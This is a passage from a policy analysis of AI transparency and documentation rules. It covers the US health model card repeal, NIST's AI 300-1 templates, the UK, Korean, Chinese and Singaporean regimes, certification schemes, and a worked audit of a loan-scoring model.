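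This evidence is weak. For the claim about clinicians, the proposal cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents health-record software companies. The first cards had been in use for less than four months, and the companies reporting that nobody read them wanted to stop producing them. Public evidence would probably be lacking even if hospitals used the cards, because staff open them inside a hospital's own software and hospitals have little reason to publish how often.

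ONC also reconsidered the benefits it had forecast in HTI-1, where it estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone because hospitals would choose models that catch more cases. By December 2025 it had found no research showing that the cards improved such choices, and it concluded that the benefits were not being realised. The original estimate may well have been too high, but less than a year of use was a short time to test a ten-year forecast.

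The companies' complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss. The rule required a card from a record-software company selling a sepsis alert, but not from a technology firm selling the same alert outside the certification programme. ONC accepted that it lacked the power to cover both. The California Department of Justice replies that certified products are so common that their standards affect the whole industry, and that ONC should not lower its requirements to match the least regulated firms. Those are reasons to keep the rule, but they don't make it fair to the companies that had to follow it.

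ONC also argued that the requirements were burdensome and discouraged innovation. But some of the burden came from another requirement, that companies support predictive tools that used any item in a standard set of health data, including the type of a patient's phone number. The same proposal narrowed that requirement separately, so ONC could have reduced the companies' costs and kept the card.

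Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, reports that ONC gave broadly similar reasons in October: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, and the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC added that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show what the card cost.

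ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that hospitals will also benefit. It expects that software companies will have more time for their customers' needs and that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors.

### The defence of the card

A large majority of the public comments on the card opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that its main readers were always the hospital staff who buy AI tools, approve them and monitor their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good answer to ONC's main argument, because a nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to read about training data and shouldn't need to if a committee read about it before the hospital started using the tool.

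California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the fullest case for the card in the letter of February 2026. His office had begun asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many hospitals relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally could not see how suppliers had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias remained.

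The inquiry began more than two years before the first cards appeared, so these findings show that hospitals needed information but not that the card met the need. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. Members of such a group are more likely than most to value transparency, and they could rate it as important without giving anything up.

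The letter's legal argument is stronger. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics as inputs. The card made it easier for hospitals to comply because it listed those inputs, yet ONC cites this anti-discrimination rule as a reason to remove the card.

A 2019 study in *Science*, cited in the letter, examined a tool that hospitals across the country used to choose patients for intensive support. The tool treated past health costs as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the tool recommended far fewer of them than it should have. A card stating that the output was "predicted cost" might have led a hospital committee to object, but the supplier could instead have written "health risk score", from which the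 committee would have learned little.

### The checks that hospitals must now arrange

Hospitals can still ask for the same information without the federal requirement. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever its supplier offers and is less likely to have anyone who can interpret the information.

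Hospitals will also have to monitor how the tools perform, since no federal rule now requires developers to do so. Many of the decision tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the anti-discrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which alerts their staff override. It gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and approval rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A model card could not have supplied that figure in advance. A hospital that kept similar records for its sepsis alert would learn how the tool performs on its own patients, which the card's monitoring section was supposed to report.

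### What evidence would have settled the question

ONC could have asked software companies how often anyone opened the cards. The companies could probably have counted, since the cards were inside their own products. Figures broken down by users' jobs would have shown whether buyers and safety staff read the cards that clinicians ignored.

Reading a card doesn't guarantee a better decision, so an experiment would be a stronger test. Researchers could ask 40 hospital committees to choose among the same six sepsis alerts, one of which had performed badly at outside hospitals, and give the cards to only half of the committees. If 19 of the 20 committees with cards avoided the bad tool, compared with 15 of the 20 without, the cards would seem to help. To test the $3 billion forecast, ONC would also have needed to know whether hospitals switched to more sensitive sepsis models after January 2025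 and then caught more cases.

Even these tests would miss any benefit that comes from companies changing their behavior because they have to publish. NIST's new draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), observes that staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible. A company that has to publish results from outside hospitals may run a test it would otherwise have skipped, and patients would benefit even if nobody read the card. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how many companies tested their tools externally before and after the rule.

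Nobody appears to have done any of this, so the card's value is unknown. ONC could reasonably ask for evidence that a costly requirement worked, but it had a simple way to collect some before ending the requirement.

### NIST's template for models

NIST's draft, AI 300-1, comes from its Zero Drafts project, which began in March 2025. A zero draft is a nearly complete text that NIST writes with public input and then gives to a standards committee, hoping to speed up the committee's work. AI 300-1 has one template for datasets and another for models. Both are for documents that an organisation publishes, whether or not it releases the dataset or model itself.

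The model template has eight main fields. The draft also includes a "default profile", a stricter and more detailed version meant to suit most organisations:

| Field | What it covers | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks, users, limitations, unsuitable uses | Optional | Recommended |
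| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payments, owners | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under set terms |
| Design | Type of model, inputs and outputs, reasons for design choices | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Training method and data | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Test methods, results, risks | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Recommended |
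| Governance | Policies, reviews, funding | Recommended | Recommended |

The basic template requires only the first field. The bank could conform with a single line such as "Applicant Score, version 1, by the credit team". Under the default profile, it would also need a short description and a version number for the document. A certificate of conformity would still be accurate if the bank left out every test result.

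The compulsory field must contain enough information for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one the document describes, which an auditor needs to establish before anything else. The default profile also has an optional field for a cryptographic signature, a code that would show whether the bank had altered the model's file since signing it.

The draft recommends, but does not require, that documents contain factual, evidence-based information, using "should" rather than "shall". It does require organisations to fill each field they use with information that matches the field's description, and an assessor might argue that a false accuracy figure doesn't match. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires the instructions for a high-risk system to be correct.

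### An optional line on interpretability

The basic template has no field on interpretability, but the default profile includes "Explainability and Interpretability" as an optional part of the design field. This part covers "any efforts to ensure" that people can understand and interpret how the model produces its outputs, and can reason about what would have changed them.

This is a better description of interpretability than ONC's. The mention of what would have changed an output is especially relevant to people who are refused loans. But the field covers efforts, not results. A bank could write that it held workshops on explainability without reporting whether any loan officers understood the scores.

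The field also suits some approaches better than others, because the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. A bank could use the field to describe a readable points formula, but if it uses SHAP to explain a neural network's decisions, SHAP might be outside the document's scope because it is a separate component.

### Profiles for particular industries

Anyone can write a further profile to adapt the template to an industry, a region or a level of risk. A profile can add fields and make optional ones compulsory, but it can't relax the basic requirements. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz expect a profile for medical datasets to require a privacy policy and one for astronomical images to leave it optional.

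Profiles could add requirements that the basic template lacks. A profile for lenders could make the interpretability field compulsory and require a figure for the share of scores that loan officers work out correctly. Hospitals could write a profile that restores most of the 31 source attributes and ask for it by name in their contracts. That would help small hospitals most, because they could use a ready-made list instead of negotiating their own.

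Any claim of conformity must state whether it refers to the basic template or to a particular profile. Buyers will need to check which, because the documentation could range from one line to a full report. Organisations that run certification schemes can also treat the draft's recommendations as requirements.

### The trade-offs that NIST lists

The draft gives two reasons for its flexibility. It has to work for every kind of model and organisation, and the qualities of a good document conflict. It lists four conflicts:

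- **Detail against discretion.** Information about training data may help a buyer but expose the people in the data, reveal trade secrets or assist attackers.
- **Detail against clarity and cost.** A long document is harder to read and more expensive to maintain.
- **Detail against being up to date.** The more a document contains, the more there is to revise when the model changes.
- **Continuous documentation against workload.** Recording decisions as they happen gives better results but takes more staff time.

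The health card is an example of the second conflict, because its 31 attributes were too many for a nurse but possibly about right for a purchasing committee. The NIST draft suggests writing separate versions for different readers, or using a layout that shows the main points first and the details on request. ONC could have tried this by giving the nurse three lines and the committee the full card.

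NIST lets each organisation set the balance according to its own objectives. That is reasonable for a research lab sharing a model, but less so for a bank, whose interest in protecting its formula conflicts with the applicant's interest in understanding it.

### Why the draft leaves out whole systems

NIST's template covers only models and datasets. It has no place to document the other parts of a loan system, such as the cut-off score, the loan officer's screen and the appeals procedure.

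Amironesei and Dunietz explain that methods of documenting whole systems are less mature and that a standard would have little literature to build on. They also found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. Many chatbots, for example, have a separate filter that checks the model's answers. If the template included the filter, it would be hard to justify leaving out the search tool or the user's screen. They invite suggestions in the draft for solving this problem.

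In its comments on NIST's earlier outline, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, called for documentation of systems. That request is justified for high-stakes uses, where the surrounding system often determines who gets hurt. It also has more precedent than NIST's explanation suggests. IBM's FactSheets covered whole AI services in 2018, and ISO/IEC 12792 has a separate part for system-level information. ONC's card described a tool's role in clinical decisions and its performance in local use. These examples don't prove that system documentation works well, but there is little evidence for model documentation either.

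### From NIST to an international standard

Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026. NIST plans to publish a final version and submit it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose the text as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it before the usual revisions and votes. NIST expects to take part as "one voice among many" and doesn't plan to maintain the document itself.

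Other countries could therefore make more fields compulsory, or remove the one on interpretability. They will also have to decide how the text fits with ISO/IEC 12792, which covers some of the same topics. NIST is considering an annex on how its draft relates to other ISO/IEC standards, but the July version contains only the annex's heading.

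## Rules and records in Britain and Asia

Organisations that use NIST's template can leave most of it blank, and nobody has to check what they write. Governments in Britain and Asia have taken other approaches. British departments must publish records of the tools they use in decisions about the public. South Korean companies must keep documents that a ministry can ask to see, and Chinese companies send theirs to the internet regulator. Singapore offers companies free software to test their own models.

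### What a British department must publish

*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes how a British algorithm that estimated exam grades unfairly benefited private school pupils in 2020. In November 2021 the UK government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing the algorithms that public bodies use. It has been mandatory for government departments since 6 February 2024. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the requirement to agencies that serve or routinely deal with the public.

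A department needs a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect people. This includes a tool that only scores applications, even if an official makes the decision. The duty starts when the department pilots the tool.

A private bank is outside these rules, but suppose a department used the loan formula to give out emergency loans. Its record would have two tiers. Under the guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), Tier 1 gives the general public a few sentences on what the tool does and why, with a contact address. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists and campaign groups, and has five parts:

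| Part of Tier 2 | Entry for the emergency-loan tool (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner and responsibility | The head of the loans division is accountable. A software firm built the tool. |
| Description and rationale | Replaces a slower manual assessment. The department considered hiring more staff instead. |
| Decision-making process | Officers see the score and what income and credit history contributed to it. They can overrule it. Applicants can appeal. |
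| Technical specification and data | Points formula, tested on 2,000 past loans, with error rates by age. |
| Risks and impact assessments | Young applicants have short credit histories, so officers recheck a sample of their refusals. |

The third part is the main improvement on a model card, because it covers what officials do with the output. The record is weaker on how the model works, because a description of the tool's logic, rules and criteria is optional. The minimum entry for a model's design is its type, so a department that replaced the formula with a neural network would only have to write "neural network".

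The guidance describes a fictional council that uses software to allocate school places. A neural network estimates each child's travel time, and a second model applies the admissions rules. The software shows officers how each factor contributed to a child's place. The council requires a score above 0.85 on a measure of equal treatment by sex and religion, and adjusts the model if the score is too low. It sets no such target for whether officers understand the explanations.

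A parent who read this record would learn that travel time matters and that a proprietary network estimates it. But an appeal is likely to succeed only if the parent shows that the council misapplied its criteria. The parent would need the estimate for their own child to show this, and a record about the tool doesn't contain it.

Departments can withhold any information they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, but they should normally give a less detailed description rather than leave a field empty. The policy warns against using commercial secrecy too broadly and states that companies selling to public bodies should expect this degree of openness.

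In November 2025 a member of parliament asked how public bodies could explain AI-driven decisions to citizens when the model is proprietary. The minister, Ian Murray, began his answer with the recording standard, according to *Public Sector* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes such answers. The standard can help people find out that a department uses a proprietary model, but it was not designed to explain individual decisions.

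### How many tools have a record

The register started slowly, with seven records in March 2024, according to Computer Weekly. That month the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, published a survey of public bodies in which only eight of the 32 respondents said they were "always or usually compliant with the standard". The government had made records mandatory just a month earlier, so the answers probably date from when they were voluntary.

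A year later, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found 33 records. According to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*, the committee concluded that too few departments were reporting openly and asked for an update on compliance within six months. The number of records reached 59 in May 2025 and 125 by April 2026.

No one can say what share of the tools in use this represents. In February 2026 Murray told parliament that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in government (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The register also covers more than high-stakes AI, including the supercomputer that produces the national weather forecast (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025).

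The government met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools that departments had identified by March of that year. The target excluded the departments' agencies, and each department drew up its own list. If an official overlooked a tool, the department could meet the target without publishing anything about it.

### What happens if a department does not publish

The duty is government policy, not law. Murray said that the government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) describes a softer rule. Only teams whose spending requests receive certain risk ratings have to explain how they will comply, and a team that answers "no" must give its reasons but isn't automatically refused. The government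 may have tightened the rule in the year between the two statements. Even under the stricter rule, a commitment made before a tool exists can't show that the eventual record is accurate.

Checks on the content are light. Managers in the department approve the record, and a central team offers advice before uploading it. Neither step involves testing the tool, so the record provides only modest assurance. Writing one takes only three to five hours once the information is available.

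In May 2025 the Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, planned to assess whether the records were achieving their purpose. It had just revised the template to better suit bought-in tools and language models. Its parent department has since had the standard reviewed with help from a Montreal research centre, and was considering the recommendations by April 2026. Such a review would be most useful if it established whether anyone affected by a decision has used a record to challenge it.

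### South Korea's duty to explain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties concern "high-impact" AI. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists the fields in the official guideline, including healthcare, recruitment, criminal investigation and loan screening, so the loan model would probably qualify. The guideline also sets out a procedure for confirming whether a system is high-impact, which can involve an expert committee.

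According to AlgeriaTech, Article 34 requires a company responsible for such a system to have a risk management plan, a way to explain the AI's decisions, protection for users and human oversight. The explanation must cover the final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as is technically possible. The company must also keep documents showing what it did to make the system safe and reliable.

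With the original formula, the bank could explain everything. If it used a neural network, it could argue that stating the main criteria behind a particular refusal was not technically possible, or it could offer SHAP values, which the ministry might not accept. Limiting the duty to what is technically possible is realistic, but it means that a lender has to explain less to its applicants if it chooses a more opaque model.

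According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a separate impact assessment under the draft decree covers who might be affected, which of their fundamental rights are at stake, and the social and economic effects. None of these concerns how the system reaches its outputs.

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*), a trivial amount for a bank. Together, Chambers and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) list the breaches that lead to fines: failing to give a required advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order, and refusing an inspection. Giving a bad explanation isn't on the list, so a bank could be fined for one only if the ministry ordered it to improve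 its explanations and it disobeyed.

Even those fines are on hold. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. A critical article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, titled *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

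Companies needed some time because a government agency published practical guidelines on high-impact AI only on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. That is a good reason to delay fines but a weaker one to delay investigations. The ministry could have asked a few banks for their files in 2026 and checked whether the explanations were adequate, without penalising anyone.

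### China's filings with the regulator

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to file information about some algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The duty covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 24, a company submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, a report assessing its own algorithm, and the text it proposes to make public, so the regulator receives more information than users do.

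Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that algorithm filings go to the central regulator, while filings for generative AI services go to its provincial offices. A product that combines both kinds of technology needs both filings.

In China, a company that builds, fine-tunes or hosts its own generative model has to file it. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market. By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed filing and 598 applications had completed registration, up from 796 and 481 four months earlier.

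According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, generative products that are already live must prominently display their filing or registration number. The process includes a security assessment, but the number isn't evidence that anyone has tested whether users can understand the product's outputs. Users could easily mistake the number for a certificate of quality.

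The scheme also uses a different test of high stakes, which is influence on public opinion. A bank's internal loan score would probably need no filing because it has no such influence. A chatbot on the bank's website might need one, although a refused loan matters far more to the applicant than a wrong answer about opening hours.

### What Singapore's toolkit computes

Singapore's AI Verify is voluntary. Two government bodies, one for media and communications and one for data protection, launched it in May 2022 after consulting with companies including the banks DBS and Standard Chartered. It consists of a testing framework and software that generates a report. Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset Singapore* lists 11 principles in the framework, with transparency and explainability as separate principles.

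The software runs technical tests for only three of these principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. The other eight, including transparency, depend on process checks, in which the company records what it does. These checks concern the organisation more than the model, as does ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission declined to adopt for the AI Act. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* matches the checks to controls in that standard.

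The toolkit uses SHAP for explainability, according to Hi-Network's *Singapore touts need for AI transparency in launch of test toolkit*. On the loan formula, it would report how much income and credit history each contributed to a score. This is useful, but it is hardly a test, because the software doesn't check whether the explanation it produces is faithful or whether a loan officer understands it. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, a vendor's guide, states that the framework doesn't award a pass or fail.

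The main reason given in the report would also depend on the reference data the bank supplied, so anyone comparing two banks' reports would first have to find out which data each had used.

A company could also disguise a biased model so that SHAP attributed its decisions to harmless factors, as Slack's group did with a classifier that judged loan applicants by gender. The toolkit's fairness test might still reveal the difference in outcomes between men and women, but only if the company included gender in the data it tested.

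The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows for independent assessment as well as self-assessment, and the toolkit's intended users include external auditors. The software is free and open source, so an auditor with the bank's model and data can repeat the calculation. When the primer was published, the toolkit worked only with models that learn from labelled examples, such as a network trained on repaid and unpaid loans, and didn't cover chatbots.

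### Which arrangement would expose a false statement

Suppose a lender's documents contain two lies. The first is that an officer reviews every refusal, and the second is that the model ignores applicants' postcodes. The chances of discovery depend on who can read the documents and who can run the model:

| Arrangement | "An officer reviews every refusal" | "The model ignores postcodes" |
|---|---|---|
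| Public register, as in Britain | Staff and refused applicants can read the claim and contradict it. | Outsiders can't run the model, so they can only look for suspicious patterns. |
| File sent to a regulator, as in China | Staff may never see the claim. | The regulator could discover the lie if it examined the model as well as the file. |
| File kept by the company, as in South Korea | The ministry could compare the claim with the company's records, once it investigates. | The ministry would need the model or someone able to test it. |
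| Self-run test, as in Singapore | The process check records the company's own answer. | An auditor who reruns the test with postcodes in the data could discover the lie. |

A public register works best for claims about people's conduct, because many people know what happens in an office and any of them can object. It does little for claims about a model's internal workings, because checking those requires access to the model, which a regulator can demand more easily than a journalist can. But a confidential file held by a regulator protects nobody if the regulator doesn't read it, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has.

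Self-run tests have the opposite weakness. Anyone with the model and the data can easily check the results, but the company decides who gets them. A British department could combine the two approaches by publishing its test results in Tier 2 and giving the National Audit Office the data and model version it used, so that an independent auditor could rerun the tests.

Missing documents are harder to detect than false ones. China's rule on displaying numbers helps, because a user who finds no number on a public chatbot has a reason to complain. British departments have no similar duty to put a record number on their decision letters. If an applicant were refused an emergency loan and found nothing in the register, they could not tell whether the department had used no algorithm or had failed to publish the record.

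## Certificates on offer and how an audit works

A bank that runs Singapore's toolkit gets a report, but not a pass or fail result. If it wants a certificate to show customers, it can have its management of AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001 or apply to IEEE for an ethics mark for its loan system. Going by the published criteria, the bank could obtain either one without showing that any loan officer understands the system's scores. German institutes have also developed methods for assessing individual systems, but the newest isn't meant for high-risk uses such as lending.

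### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. According to DQS, a certification body, the standard has ten main clauses followed by annexes, which include a list of controls and a list of possible objectives, such as transparency and explainability. The organisation chooses its own objectives and uses a "statement of applicability" to record which controls it applies.

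A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. Its clauses appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to assess certifiers. Auditors have to determine whether the client has achieved its objectives. An auditor should ask for the results if the bank's objective is that nine in ten loan officers can explain a score, but only needs evidence that the manuals arrived if the objective is that every officer receives one.

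Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including one year with AI systems. The team must also know machine learning methods, though one member can make up for gaps in another's knowledge. Certification runs in three-year cycles, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years. The client must report major changes to its management system without delay, but the examples given don't include retraining a model.

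An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products. One issued in April 2026 to Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, includes this notice and covers the company's use of AI in consulting, in internal processes and to support software development. A customer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001" on a supplier's website could easily assume that someone had tested the product.

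Nobody seems to know how many organisations have such a certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, but the 16 standards it covers don't include ISO/IEC 42001. The figures come from an international database that would give an incomplete count anyway. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, tells certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it won't object if they stay out of the database, and that publishing certificates there may even be inadmissible.

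Tesseract Academy points out that ISO/IEC 42006 appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. The earliest certificates therefore came from certifiers that nobody could have checked against ISO/IEC 42006. A buyer who receives one of these certificates should ask when the last audit took place and whether the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 at the time.

### IEEE's mark for a system

IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses a product, service or system for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The bank would first agree the scope with IEEE, and a risk profile would then determine which criteria apply. An assessor explains the criteria and comments on the bank's evidence. According to IEEE, the bank uses these comments to write a "Case for Ethics", which a separate certifier reviews before issuing the mark.

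IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) publishes the top level of the transparency criteria. Several of the criteria would help an auditor. The bank would have to log the system's outcome for every input, publish a summary of the design, and tell users when the system's behaviour changes. It couldn't use trade secrets to avoid transparency, and would have to document why it withheld anything. The evidence can include manuals, logs, accuracy figures, audit reports and interviews with staff. The certifier scores the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually a pass.

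None of the public criteria requires faithful explanations or a test of whether users understand them. One requires that users can challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently", but the required evidence is only that a mechanism exists. An online complaints form might be enough, even if loan applicants didn't know what to challenge. IEEE has two further levels of criteria, and a high-impact system must satisfy all the requirements, so a loan system might have to meet stricter criteria than the public ones.

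One mandatory requirement is also carelessly drafted. It reads "Presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", but the evidence listed for it is the absence of such cases. Any sensible assessor would follow the evidence column, but a company that failed on this point would have good grounds for an appeal.

In 2026 IEEE also offered a lesser logo, "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". Assessed companies paid $499 a year to be listed in a register and could upgrade to full certification for $2,999. IEEE acknowledged that these assessments didn't meet the requirements for certification, but advertised them as proof of a company's "dedication to ethical AI".

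It is hard to judge how widely companies use the programme, because neither of the following sources gives a total. IEEE names Vienna as the first city to earn the mark, and *The Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (Hessami, 2024) mentions pilots in community and financial services.

### German methods for testing a system

The German approach comes from product testing, in which an assessor examines the product itself. The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published an assessment catalogue in July 2021, and an English version followed, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). Under the catalogue, a developer analyses the risks of an AI application, sets targets and documents the measures that meet them. The catalogue treats transparency for users and for experts separately, which suits a bank whose applicants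 and auditors need different explanations.

Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) reports successful trials of the catalogue with companies but does not say how many. In *AI Assessment as a Building Block for Operationalizing the AI Act*, a Lamarr Institute talk on pilot assessments, Schmitz distinguishes between assessing the organisation and assessing the system, and notes that many requirements are still abstract.

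The catalogue was one of the sources for the MISSION KI quality standard, which a government-funded project launched in November 2025. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the partners included PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and Fraunhofer IAIS. The standard is voluntary and covers only systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so the bank could use it for a program that sorts customers' emails but not for the loan model.

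The OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes an assessment in which a company first decides how much protection its use of AI needs under each heading, including "explainability and interpretability". The company then grades itself from A to D on specific points and attaches evidence. If the need is high, only an A is good enough. External validation is optional, and the result is a plausibility check that doesn't measure the remaining risk.

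The result applies only to the version assessed, and lapses if the company significantly modifies the system or if conditions change materially. This limit is worth copying. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the bank could remain valid through several changes of loan model. The OECD's entry doesn't yet list any examples of the standard in use.

Smaller schemes are also appearing. Know Center (2026) offers a quality seal that treats transparency, explainability and fairness as a single principle, alongside others such as economic viability and "digital humanism". A Swiss project drew on 38 standards to design a certification scheme, and *certAInty* (Denzel, Forster and colleagues, 2025) counts 95 techniques for measuring attributes such as explainability, robustness and security. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes building the scheme into the tools that developers already use,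 so that compliance work continues as the system changes. Finding a technique is easier than agreeing on which ones to accept and what result is good enough.

### What ISO/IEC 42007 would add

A scheme for certifying AI systems needs rules on which properties to assess, how to assess them and what to put on the certificate. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42007 would offer guidance on writing those rules. Comments on the draft closed on 3 November 2026, according to OIML's *International Standards on AI*. A lenders' association could use the standard to design a scheme for loan models, but a bank couldn't be certified against the standard itself.

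ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft, lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including explainability. The draft warns that a property will probably be dropped if nobody can describe it in a measurable way. In this version, the table of assessment methods is still blank for all 25.

The draft's model certificate would be far more useful to a buyer than one for a management system, because it would identify the exact system and give its intended users and uses, any uses to avoid, and an expiry date. The draft doesn't settle how to handle updates, and its note on when a patch should trigger a new assessment begins "Not sure how to tackle this."

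They also disagreed about combining the two kinds of certificate. Supporters thought that certifying both the system and its maker's management gave the strongest basis for trust. Critics replied that a management system lets the organisation set its own objectives, which may be lower than others would accept. The critics have the better argument if the management certificate replaces tests of the system. Used alongside those tests, it would show whether the bank is likely to maintain the model properly between assessments.

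### An audit of the loan model, step by step

Suppose a lenders' scheme requires an audit of the loan system, including its explanations. According to the bank's file, an applicant's score is 2 times income plus years of credit history, and applicants who score above 10 get loans. The results below are invented.

The auditor checks that the documents match the running system by submitting test applications and comparing the scores with the documented formula. An application with income 3 and history 2 scores 8, as it should. One with income 2 and history 8 should score 12, but the system returns 9 and refuses the loan. Months earlier, a programmer had capped credit history at five years and told nobody. The cap penalises people with low incomes and long histories, such as pensioners.

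The auditor traces decisions from the logs by drawing 50 at random, recalculating each score, and checking the inputs against the applicants' papers. Three scores don't match the documented formula, all because of the cap. One income is also wrong because a clerk typed 3 when the payslip supported 5.

An auditor who checks 50 random cases has about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 6% of decisions, and about a 60% chance of missing one that affects 1%. To have a 95% chance of catching the rarer fault, the auditor would need to check around 300 cases.

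**The auditor reruns the explanations.** After the bank removes the cap, the auditor takes 40 refusal letters and works out the main reason for each refusal again, comparing each applicant with those who only just passed, as the scheme requires. The letter to the applicant who scored 8 gives "income" as the main reason, because the bank had compared her with all applicants. Compared with the required group, the main reason is her credit history. The main reason changes in 12 of the 40 letters.

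**Stability and faithfulness tests.** The formula gives the same explanation every time. For a neural network, the auditor could run the stability test with 100 explanations of each refusal, then run the deletion test on the reason given in each letter.

The auditor first watches loan officers do their ordinary work, which may reveal that they never open the explanation screen. Then 20 officers each review ten applications, four of which have wrong scores. The ten officers who see explanations catch 26 of their 40 errors, and the ten who don't catch 24 of theirs. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the auditor can report that officers missed 30 of 80 errors, but not that the explanations helped.

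Each written finding should identify the requirement, the evidence and the model version, so that someone else could repeat the check. For example, an auditor should write "The technical file omits a cap on credit history; 3 of 50 logged scores differ from the documented formula" rather than "Documentation needs improvement."

An audit for ISO/IEC 42001 would omit much of this:

| Step | What a management-system audit would probably do instead |
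|---|---|
| Compare documents with the running system | Check that the bank has a procedure for changes and keeps records of them |
| Trace decisions | Look at some logs, without recalculating the scores |
| Rerun explanations | Omit |
| Test stability and faithfulness | Omit, unless the bank planned such tests, in which case check that it ran them |
| Watch officers | Interview officers and inspect their training records; omit the test with wrong scores |
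| Write findings | Report on the management system, not on the model |

A thorough auditor might do more, because ISO/IEC 42006 allows for access to source code and raw data. The management audit also has the advantage that it could reveal that programmers can change a model without approval. That weakness would explain the undocumented cap and might affect every other model at the bank.

### What each level of access permits

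The auditor found the cap only because one of the test applications had a history longer than five years. Someone with the source code would have seen the cap immediately. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that auditors who can only query a system have a poor basis for predicting its behavior on new inputs, cannot study its parts separately, and must rely on unreliable explanation methods. Queries can also reveal a failure without showing how to fix it.

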